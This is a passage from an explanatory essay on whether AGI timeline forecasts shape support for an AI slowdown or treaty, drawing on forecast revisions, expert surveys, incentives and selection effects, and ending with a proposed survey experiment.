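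Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI fell from around 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, and to about 2030 by the end of that year. In December 2025 his project pushed its forecast date for automated coding back by several years, but seven months later it still recommended the slowdown. A change of a few years in either direction evidently made little difference to that recommendation. This is reasonable if a treaty takes about four years to negotiate and the new date is still close.

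### Surveys that come near the question

Nobody seems to have surveyed the same people on when they expect AGI, how fast they expect takeoff to be and whether they want a binding agreement, and then published how the answers correlate, though several surveys come close.

Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AGI would come and whether to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About two-thirds thought that AGI already existed or would within five years, and almost 40% wanted to slow down. Even if everyone who wanted to slow down was among the two-thirds, at least a quarter of all respondents had a short timeline and didn't choose slowing, though some of them may have wanted to stop altogether. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what is probably the same survey and reports that more than half favoured slowing or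 stopping. If the figure was just over half, roughly one in eight respondents or more had a short timeline and wanted neither. This suggests that a short timeline isn't enough to make a researcher want a slowdown, but the sample is small, and supporting a slowdown is not the same as supporting a treaty.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked the security practitioners about both timelines and governance. Their analysis is mainly descriptive, so it doesn't test whether respondents with shorter timelines favour stronger rules. Some respondents stressed winning the competition, and others wanted to move resources into arms control. The sample is entirely American, and the study's funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on AI risk.

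The Council on Foreign Relations has asked about governance in more detail. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that foreign policy experts saw a US-China deal as the most likely route to a binding agreement, and that over 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. Their summary gives no AGI dates. In a survey that Tech Brew (2025) covered, 51% of researchers said AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, though the question didn't mention a date. Four in ten said developers shouldn't build AI as quickly as possible.

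### Whether the policy comes first

People may also adopt the forecast that suits the policy they already want. A chief executive who is raising money benefits if investors think AGI is near. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) reported that many researchers regard claims that AGI is near as marketing, and several of the security practitioners said that companies define AGI in ways that attract investment. Campaigners for a treaty also have a reason to prefer early dates, because early dates make their cause urgent.

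Opponents of regulation have the opposite incentive. LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away and stood to lose from limits on open models. These incentives don't show that anyone's forecast is wrong or insincere. Marketing is also a poor explanation for the calls for a slowdown in 2026, since investors don't usually pay more for a company that asks governments to hold it back. A cynic could answer that rules applying to every company would protect the leading ones from newer competitors.

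Selection could produce the same pattern without any bias in reasoning. Someone who expects AGI in three years is more likely to join an AI company or a group like MIRI than someone who expects it in fifty. Each organisation then ends up with a typical forecast and policy, even if nobody there derived one from the other.

One sign of honest forecasting is a change that hurts the forecaster's own cause. In December 2025, for example, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, which made its upcoming proposal look less urgent. An experiment would be more conclusive. Researchers could ask people how fast they expect takeoff to be and whether they support a specific agreement, show a random half of them good evidence that takeoff will be slow, and then ask everyone again. If the evidence changed people's forecasts but not their support for the agreement, takeoff speed did not decide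 their positions.
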